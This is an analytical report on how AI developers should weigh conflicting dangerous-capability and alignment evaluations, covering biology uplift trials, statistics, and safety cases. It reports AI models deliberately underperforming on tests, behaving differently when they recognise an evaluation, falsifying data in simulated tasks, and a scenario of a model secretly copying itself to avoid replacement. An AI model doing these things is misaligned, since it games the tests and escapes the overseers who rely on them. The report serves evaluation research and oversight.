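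Outside evaluators and company staff may also disagree because they tested different versions of a model. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators and government bodies mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they had no other access. That was in early 2025, and the AI Security Institute has since tested Astra with its cyber filters off. But when an outside evaluator finds less danger than the company did, it is still worth asking which version the evaluator could use.

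### Elicitation and the assumed attacker

When two teams put different amounts of effort into a capability evaluation, the higher score is usually better evidence of what the model can do, for the same reason that OpenAI's successful attacks with Astra were stronger evidence than Irregular's failures. The exception is when the higher score depended on help that no real attacker could get, such as hints from someone who knows the answer.

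Differences in effort can be hard to see, and even a helpful-only version of a model can hold back. Anthropic asked a helpful-only Opus 4 for detailed instructions for making influenza virus. In about 2% of the transcripts in which the model reasoned at length, it planned to give a less detailed answer to avoid harm. Holding back this rarely wouldn't change a score much, but evaluators can detect it only by reading the transcripts.

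Results also depend on who is using the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices access to several leading models and compared their answers with those of the models working alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the models alone 49.2%, so the novices would have done better to copy the models' answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. A model's own score can therefore overstate or understate what people will achieve with it.

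Teams may also have different attackers in mind. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial from the summer of 2025 in which novices with AI models succeeded at molecular cloning slightly less often than those without. The models were not quite the same, since GPT-5 became available only late in that trial. But a better protocol mainly helps someone who can already carry one out, and the novices could not. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in biology make a similar distinction between novices and experts. A team could correctly report a large effect for one group and none for the other.

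### The same question: biology tests and laboratory work

The best-documented example of results that seem to conflict concerns whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang and colleagues then found that such models also helped novices. Their 57 participants spent up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks. With AI, the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. The comparison with experts is loose because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

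Hong and colleagues tested whether this help carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory across 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and all the materials were harmless or low-risk. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right reagents from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

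The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed all three. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

| Outcome | Success with AI relative to success without | 95% interval |
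|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes (preparatory) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, that difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), though Hong and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons, so the result deserves some caution. But the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that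 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The first four checks do little to explain why the two studies differ. Both used models from mid-2025 and tested novices. The safety classifiers were off in the laboratory trial, while safeguards stayed in place in the computer study, although nearly 90% of its participants gave no sign of trouble getting past them. If safeguards explained the gap, the laboratory trial should have found the larger benefit, but it found the smaller one. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the laboratory results do not exclude a substantial effect.

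The results probably differ mostly because the studies tested different things. Troubleshooting tests give the model a problem that an expert has already described in technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, recognize a bad answer and do the work by hand. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model can therefore answer troubleshooting questions better than most virologists and still be of limited use to a beginner in the laboratory.

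Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They concluded that frequent bad advice from the models, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held participants back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, recommending the right DNA fragments and assembly method where an older model had chosen the wrong ones.

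The novices failed partly because the models gave them bad advice, so the benefit of using a model has probably grown since 2025 as models have improved. Better models would have changed little if the novices had failed only because they were clumsy. A team that cites the trial to dispute a worrying score from a late-2026 model is comparing different model versions, and needs a new trial to make its case.

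People who disagree about such evidence can still learn from it together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents gave a much narrower range of forecasts for biological risk after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both, it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the evidence and how much from moving towards the group. They also said they would associate a fivefold benefit in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Teams in a dispute could likewise write down what each possible result would imply before running the next test.

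### The pass mark

Two teams can reach opposite verdicts from identical results if they set different pass marks. In a capability evaluation, the pass mark is called the indicative threshold. The rule for counting an attempt as a success matters just as much to the verdict.

Hong and colleagues counted the cloning task as a success only if a participant produced two pieces of DNA without errors, apart from a few permitted variants. The AI group did slightly worse than the others by that rule. The researchers also recorded an easier milestone, producing one piece with no more than ten mutations, which was reached by 28.6% of the AI group and 23.7% of the others. Neither difference is significant, but two teams that each used one of these rules would disagree about whether AI had slightly helped or slightly hindered novices.

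A single "pass" can also combine several judgments. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, collected 54 model answers to prompts with ambiguous or conflicting instructions. 36 answers fully completed the task and 46 complied with the safety policy, so the pass rate would be 67% or 85% depending on which judgment defines a pass. Reynolds also had a language model grade the answers. It often agreed with the human labels, but mostly because one label was much more common than the others. It did not match the human label on any answer marked as risky or as a partial success. The sample is small and the labels come from one person. Still, a team that changes its automatic grader, or the grader's instructions, has changed its test and should not compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

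If both teams have kept the model's original answers, they can check whether scoring caused the conflict without running the model again. Each team scores the other's answers, and if the verdicts then match, the conflict came from a difference in scoring.

### Enough trials

Suppose two teams have matched everything so far, and a model needs stronger safeguards if it succeeds in at least 40% of trials. Team A records 22 successes in 50 trials (44%) and reports that the model has reached the threshold. Team B records 16 in 50 (32%) and reports that it has not.

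The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the teams repeated their tests, is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50) ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.25, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.21. If the model succeeded equally often under both teams, they would still see a gap at least this large about one time in five.

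It would also be wrong to conclude that the teams agree. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +31 points, so the true difference could be nothing or could be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 12 points at the usual 5% significance level, each team would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 0.12² ≈ 250 trials.

The teams disagree less than their opposite verdicts suggest, because the 40% pass mark lies between two uncertain estimates. Team A's 95% interval runs from about 31% to 58% and Team B's from about 21% to 46%, so neither team has shown whether the model's success rate is above or below 40%. If the true rate were 38%, two careful teams running 50 trials each would reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

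If the conditions match, the teams can combine their results into 38 successes in 100 trials. The interval runs from about 29% to 48%, which still includes the 40% pass mark. Reliably showing that a true rate of 38% is below 40% would take more than 4,000 trials. When a model is that close to the pass mark, more testing is a poor way to settle the dispute, and the teams do better to report jointly that they cannot tell.

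These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often false. Reynolds had 54 answers to only 18 prompts, and accounting for this made the margins of error too wide to support most conclusions about the grader. In the example, each team might have used ten tasks of its own and tried each one five times. If half the variation in results comes from differences in task difficulty, each team's 50 trials carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap rises from 9.6 to about 17 points.

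The laboratory trial had a similar problem because few people in either group finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but only nine people succeeded, which is too few for a team to cite the trial as proof of no benefit.

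## Judging which evaluation is more valid

Two results can pass all of these checks and still support different verdicts. A virology quiz and a laboratory trial may both be accurate, for instance, but the company needs one decision about biological risk. Its staff then have to judge validity, which is how well a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A high quiz score is good evidence that a model can answer questions about virology, but much weaker evidence that it could help a novice make a virus.

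### What can make a result misleading

A test may measure something other than the ability or tendency that matters. Many alignment evaluations describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how an AI agent behaves when it can act. In one of its examples, a model reads a short prompt stating that its company will replace it tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at the company might learn the same thing from an email among lunch plans, project files and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice on its own that it could copy itself, and it would have the tools to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary. Still, if a model does well on a questionnaire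 and badly in a test where it can act, the questionnaire is a weak reason to dismiss the bad result.

A test can also measure the right thing but fail to predict what happens elsewhere. Models from mid-2025 beat most virologists at troubleshooting questions, yet they gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. OpenAI tried to check this kind of validity for its simulation of internal coding tasks. It started each task from a real conversation, had Astra continue it, and asked another model to pick out the real continuation. The judge mistook Astra's version for the real one 42.6% of the time, and a perfect imitation would produce 50%. This is encouraging, but a judge that was bad at telling the two apart would also score near 50%.

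Unsound scoring can give the same mark to very different behavior. In OpenAI's honeypot test, a run counts as aligned if the model does not try to exploit the honeypot. A model would pass whether it avoided the trap because it recognized it or because it respected the limits of its task. OpenAI therefore has another model read the reasoning in passing runs and flag those where the model seems to have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. The company cautions that these flags are interpretations of what the model wrote and do not establish the cause of its behavior.

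Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best tools available. If it planned to publish the weights, it would also train the model further, because attackers could do the same.

Finally, the model may have seen the test material during training. According to OpenAI's figures, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to 39.0% on a version built from flaws from June to August 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder. Astra leads on both versions, so the comparison between the models is better supported than the claim that Astra can exploit every flaw of this kind.

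### Why a success usually proves more than a failure

A successful attack proves that a model has an ability, while a failed one may only reflect weak elicitation, which is why OpenAI treats its capability scores as lower bounds. Bayes' rule shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Let *a* be the probability that the model succeeds on a test if it has the ability, and *b* the probability that it succeeds if it does not. The probability that the model has the ability is then *a* / (*a* + *b*) after a success and (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)) after a failure.

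| Test | *a* | *b* | Probability of the ability after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demonstration, strong elicitation | 0.80 | 0.02 | 98% | 17% |
| Direct demonstration, weak elicitation | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
| Easy quiz on related knowledge | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |

When elicitation is weak, a success is still strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure only lowers the probability that it does from 50% to 42%. If one team reports a success and another a failure, the weight of the failure depends on how likely the second team was to succeed if the model had the ability. That team can estimate this by trying its method on a model known to have the ability, or on a task that the model being evaluated has already done.

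The asymmetry depends on *b* being small. A success can come from a remembered answer, a hint, a scoring mistake or a target with missing protections, like the first browser build that Astra attacked. A team that doubts a success should look for a specific explanation like these, not just point out that other attempts failed.

### When only the failure is informative

For the quiz in the table, by contrast, failing is reassuring, but passing barely changes the estimate because many harmless models would pass. This happens when a test measures something necessary but far from sufficient for a dangerous act. A model probably cannot teach a novice to grow viruses without knowing anything about it, but even a knowledgeable model may be unable to notice the novice's mistakes and explain how to fix them.

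OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, likewise states that some of its automated pre-release tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model passing them does not establish that it has reached the threshold. To validate the results, OpenAI also considers red-teaming by human experts, expert advice and expensive outside evaluations, and reaches a "holistic judgment" on all of the evidence.

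A low score can rule out a dangerous capability, even though scores are treated as lower bounds and a low one may only reflect weak elicitation. This requires that the testers elicited the model well, that the skill tested is necessary for the dangerous capability, and that the score is far enough below the danger level to leave room for later improvements. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its Safety Advisory Group may conclude from low automated scores that a model is below High without commissioning a deeper study, so an indicative threshold has to be well below the level at which the danger begins. A score just under the threshold is much weaker evidence than a score near zero, although both lead to the same formal result.

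Organizations can't always settle a contradiction by accepting the higher result or the more realistic test. A high quiz score and a failed laboratory trial, for example, may both be weak evidence about the danger. A company's policy therefore has to cover cases where the company still doesn't know how great the danger is after both evaluations.

### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

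A failure is even less reassuring if the model might have failed on purpose. Suppose, in the table's first row, that a model with the ability has a 50% chance of hiding it. Its chance of succeeding then falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to only 38%, instead of 17%. A success remains about as convincing as before.

Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected when testers ask it to. Looking only at a model's actions does not help much, because deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model could have scored. Setting that limit is a judgment based on little data, and two teams could easily choose different limits.

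Alignment evaluations have a related weakness. A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it expects someone to be watching. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests. It gave them transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, each followed by questions such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or measured performance. Given a random test transcript and a random transcript of real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

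These figures show whether models can recognize an evaluation when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it. The models also often mistook real conversations for evaluations. In a smaller experiment with six models, roughly half the answers to Li and colleagues' questions about real use were "evaluation." A model that suspicious in ordinary use might keep up its good behavior there too. But OpenAI found unprompted signs of suspicion in only 0.76% of its original coding traffic, so counting on this would be unwise.

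Astra's measured rate of evaluation awareness varied widely between tests. OpenAI found signs of it in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and found signs in 41.1% of samples at a lower reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. At the lower setting, the older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7% of samples.

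Astra's results in Apollo's behavioral tests looked excellent. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because awareness of being tested was so common and Apollo had only three days for testing. OpenAI's system card suggests that evaluators can treat such tests like ones the model saw during training.

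A model that often suspects it is being tested may still behave well for other reasons. When OpenAI compared only the coding tasks in which neither model had shown signs of suspecting a test, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, versus 53% fewer across all tasks. If Astra's advantage came mainly from openly suspecting a test, it should have shrunk. The comparison cannot rule out suspicion that a model never wrote down, and this limitation matters for Astra because it has become better at controlling its written reasoning.

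Awareness of being tested can also make a model safer in some runs and less safe in others. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests the safety of models from chat to robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The scenarios may explain part of the difference, since a blatant hazard could make a model both suspicious and careful. In one *SayDo* run, a model noticed that it was in a simulated evaluation and considered that refusing might be right, but then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

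The model in that example seems to have thought it was taking a capabilities test, which may explain its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a test's requests when they think it measures capabilities, so lumping all awareness together can hide opposite effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found little agreement among them. A team that cites one awareness figure to dismiss a colleague's result should therefore explain what the figure measures and in which direction awareness probably pushed the model's behavior.

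When a model behaves badly, it is especially hard to tell which way its awareness of being tested changed its behavior. A model might attack a simulated project because it thinks nothing is real, as the British institute warned about Astra. Bad behavior in a test still shows that the model will act that way under some conditions, while good behavior from a model that is highly aware of being tested doesn't show how it would act if it were unaware. I would therefore discount good results for awareness more than bad ones.

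### The argument from not being able to rule out a risk

If failures are weak evidence, a company may be unable to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. One response is to apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and the tests probably understate the model's ability, a lack of proof that the model is dangerous does not justify treating it as safe. OpenAI follows this reasoning in its governance document, which reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

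Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections for the same reason. Its 2025 policy also required a follow-up assessment after such an upgrade to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

The objection is that this argument no longer helps to distinguish between models once no test can rule out the risk. Anthropic (2026) describes getting close to that point in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. If every new model falls into this zone, announcing that another has done so gives the public no information about that model.

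The objection is even stronger for the highest thresholds, where safeguards may not exist. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. If doubt alone triggered that rule and no test could remove the doubt, the halt could last indefinitely, and people would have a strong incentive to weaken what "rule out" means. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but its case was weak because it could not tell them with confidence that a model had crossed one.

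A defender of the rule can reply that a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't separate one new model from another. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and reports that it could apply the stronger safeguards at reasonable cost. Once every new model has those safeguards, the company can spend less effort arguing about whether a model needs them and more on testing whether they work. It can at least measure how well a filter withstands attempts to break it.

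Doubt can also be temporary. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and within a month its experts had direct evidence that it was. The rule gave the company a reason to be careful while it investigated. This approach works when a better test can be run within weeks, as it could for hacking. It is harder to use in biology, where the informative studies take months.

Anthropic instead moved away from fixed levels. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the first assessment under the new policy put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds. An overall assessment can use weak evidence from many sources without forcing it into a verdict that no single test supports, but it also gives the company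 more discretion. GovAI notes that the old policy linked capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. A safety researcher only had to establish doubt under a rule like that, but in an overall assessment has to persuade the decision-makers that the doubt matters enough.

I think the rule still works for safeguards that are ready and affordable, because the objection shows only that the threshold has become uninformative, and the safeguards may be useful anyway. The rule is a poor basis for deciding whether to halt work indefinitely, which requires estimating how likely the harm is and what would be lost by delaying.

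### Listing the reasons a safety argument could fail

Disputes about validity easily become too general to settle, with one team calling a test unrealistic and the other calling the criticism speculative. A safety case can make the dispute more precise by dividing the broad claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Reviewers then attach "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, may fail. A conflicting test result becomes a defeater for one claim, and the team making the case can answer it with evidence, narrow the claim, or explain why it accepts the remaining doubt.

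*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). It made two claims. First, to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). Second, tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. The conclusion follows if both claims are true, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

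The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted half of them. Here are some examples.

| DeepMind's claim | Defeater | Noted by DeepMind? | Reviewers' suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans | The model may act faster than people can oversee it | Yes | Require less stealth in the argument, or show that oversight of AI is stronger |
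| The stealth tests reflect stealth in real use | They mostly test the model alone, without the tools and other software around it | No | Test the whole system, or narrow the claim |
| The model really did badly on the tests | Weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or evaluation awareness could explain the scores | Yes | None listed |
| The awareness tests cover what matters | They miss knowledge that builds up in memory over several sessions | No | Add tests with memory and several sessions |

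The table also shows why more tests of the same kind would not settle the dispute. Repeating the stealth tests would give DeepMind a more precise score for the model alone, but no new information about the model with its tools.

Barrett and colleagues found that the stealth results moderately support the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Rating the narrow and broad claims separately is a better way to report a disagreement than declaring a test valid or invalid, because the two sides may agree on the narrow claim and can concentrate on the broader one. The reviewers also considered giving the evidence numerical weights, like the probabilities in the invented example above, but left figures out of their main findings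 because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012 a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Ordinary oversight missed both changes even though nobody had hidden them. Because both were accidents, they count less against DeepMind's argument about scheming than against its headline claim, which did not mention scheming and covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

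The method also has weaknesses. The reviewers say a company cannot accept the remaining risk while defeaters stay unanswered. Applied strictly, this standard has the same problem as the "cannot rule out" argument, because no developer can currently prove that a model isn't underperforming on purpose. Some defeaters will stay open, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Reviewers can also produce defeaters more easily than a developer can answer them, and these reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe. That is a reasonable way to counter a developer's bias, but the number of defeaters they list doesn't measure how dangerous the system is.

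The review also took six people about a day a week for three months, while Apollo had three days to test Astra. A company with a release planned for next week could not commission such a review, but it could write down its main claims early and ask each evaluation team which claims its results support or undermine.

Even a well-documented argument is of little use if the person deciding does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. Their August paper proposes four checks on the reasoning:

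- whether the argument is consistent and supports its conclusion
- whether evidence supports the claims it rests on
- whether its simplifications are "true enough" for this decision
- whether it agrees with what people outside the project know, with an explanation for any surprises.

Checking whether a test's simplifications suit its purpose is particularly useful when evaluations conflict. Every test simplifies, so calling one unrealistic is a weak objection. Testing a model without its tools may be good enough for measuring its knowledge of chemistry but far too crude for predicting whether the deployed agent could evade monitoring. The teams therefore have to discuss whether the simplification could change the decision at hand.

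The decision-maker would also write a personal statement that they understand the case well enough to decide, and would have to explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. In the statement, they would list what they do not understand and whether it matters. Under this method, even a feeling of unease is a lead for finding defeaters. If OpenAI had used this method for the GPT-4o update, someone would have had to follow up the testers' unease by looking for weaknesses in the favorable results, and might have found them in time.

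That remains speculation, because nobody has published a trial of the method in a real release. The researchers applied it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. They found that working through the method led them to change the planned system and its safety argument. This is promising, but the same people designed and judged the exercise.

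### Which arguments have prevailed in public

OpenAI accepted the argument that a success outweighs failures when it rated Astra Critical. The "cannot rule out" argument led to stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 and to OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra. Concern about evaluation awareness has been less decisive. OpenAI published Apollo's warning about Astra but still released the model, describing it as better aligned than Sol.

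Events outside the tests have also changed a company's risk assessment. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It did so even though outside testing by METR was consistent with its overall assessment. An incident is strong evidence that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often, and a company that waits for incidents learns about some failures too late.

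These few decisions are weak evidence about which arguments persuade people, especially because the companies supplied the reasons. The results also fit a less flattering explanation, in which cautious arguments succeed when the safeguards are nearly ready and have more trouble when acting on them would delay a launch. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against that explanation, but the model had done badly on its tests, so nobody had to argue that a good result was invalid. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

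## Deciding when the conflict remains

Two teams can compare their methods, argue about validity, and still have one test that indicates danger and another that does not. The company must then add safeguards, go ahead without them, or run another test. The best choice depends on how often each test is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Combining the two results

Medical researchers describe a test's errors with two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* defines sensitivity as the proportion of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity as the proportion of people without it who test negative. For an AI evaluation, the "condition" could be a dangerous capability. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 90 of every 100 models with the capability. If its specificity is 0.80, it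 also wrongly flags 20 of every 100 models without it.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result indicates that a model is dangerous or harmless. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is harmless. For a positive result this equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a negative result (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A result with a ratio above 1 raises the probability that the model is dangerous, and a result with a ratio below 1 lowers it.

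This section uses one invented example throughout. Before testing a model, a company thinks the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company has two tests.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio if positive | Likelihood ratio if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 12 | 0.42 |

Test A might be a quiz that few dangerous models would fail but many harmless ones would pass. Test B might be a hard practical exercise that harmless models almost never complete and dangerous ones often fail. The model passes the quiz, which is a positive result for danger, but fails the exercise, which is a negative one.

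To combine the results, the company turns the 10% into odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by both ratios:

(1/9) × 4.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.21.

Odds of 0.21 to 1 equal a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%. Counting the outcomes for 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous, gives the same answer.

| Results | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with these results is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
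| Both positive | 54 | 9 | 86% |
| A positive, B negative | 36 | 171 | 17% |
| A negative, B positive | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| Both negative | 4 | 684 | 0.6% |

The model is probably harmless, as team B would say, but taken together, the conflicting results make it more likely to be dangerous than it seemed before testing.

The starting estimate matters a great deal. With the same two results, someone who began at 5% ends at 9%, and someone who began at 20% ends at 32%. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by Robert Aumann that if perfectly rational people start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge among them what each now believes, they cannot end up with different probabilities. According to the paper, real people probably don't meet these conditions, especially the first. But the theorem suggests that when two teams agree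 about the tests and still disagree about the risk, they probably started from different estimates, or one team knows something that it has not told the other. It helps if both teams write down their starting estimates before the results arrive, because it is easy to adjust them afterwards to get the answer one wants.

### Two fixed rules

A company might prefer to use a fixed rule instead of estimating a probability for every model. The cautious rule is to act if either test is positive. It misses a dangerous model only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of the time. The permissive rule is to act only if both tests are positive. It restricts a harmless model only when both tests give a false alarm, which happens 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of the time.

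| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 100 dangerous models | Needlessly restricted, of 900 harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either test is positive | 0.96 | 0.76 | 4 | 216 |
| Act only if both are positive | 0.54 | 0.99 | 46 | 9 |

Adding safeguards whenever the tests cannot rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, is close to the cautious rule. That rule produces more false alarms as the number of tests grows. If ten independent tests each have a specificity of 0.95, at least one will give a false alarm for about 40% of harmless models (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company that runs dozens of tests would have to either make each one harder to trigger or restrict nearly every model. Requiring every test to be positive has the opposite problem, because one insensitive test could clear a dangerous model.

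### What each mistake would cost

Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *M* the cost of missing a danger that the safeguards would have prevented. If the chance of danger is *p*, adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and leaving them out has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

At 17%, the decision changes when *M* reaches about 4.75 times *C*. In the table of 1,000 models, 171 harmless models and 36 dangerous ones have these results, and 171 / 36 = 4.75.

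If the safety team thinks a missed danger would be eight times as bad as needless safeguards, it should act when the probability of danger is above 11%. If the product team thinks it would be only three times as bad, its threshold should be 25%. Both teams can therefore accept the 17% estimate and still disagree about whether to act. Rerunning either test would waste time if they actually disagree about *M*, how many times worse a missed danger would be.

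The costs also determine which fixed rule is best. When *M* is less than 4.75 times *C*, the company should act only if both tests are positive. When *M* is more than 6 times *C*, it should act if either test is positive. Between those values, it should follow test A and ignore test B. If *M* is more than 171 times *C*, it should add the safeguards even when both tests are negative, so it would not need to run the tests for this decision.

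For catastrophic risks, *M* may be enormous, but it is very hard to estimate. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most dangerous models would probably never cause such a disaster, and safeguards would not prevent every one. If safeguards on a dangerous model would lower the probability of $200 billion in damage by one percentage point, *M* is $2 billion. At 17%, safeguards would then be worth adding as long as needless ones cost less than about $420 million. If they lowered the probability by only a tenth of a point, the limit would be $42 million. Nobody can currently estimate that reduction to within a factor of ten, so this uncertainty can matter more than the conflict between the tests.

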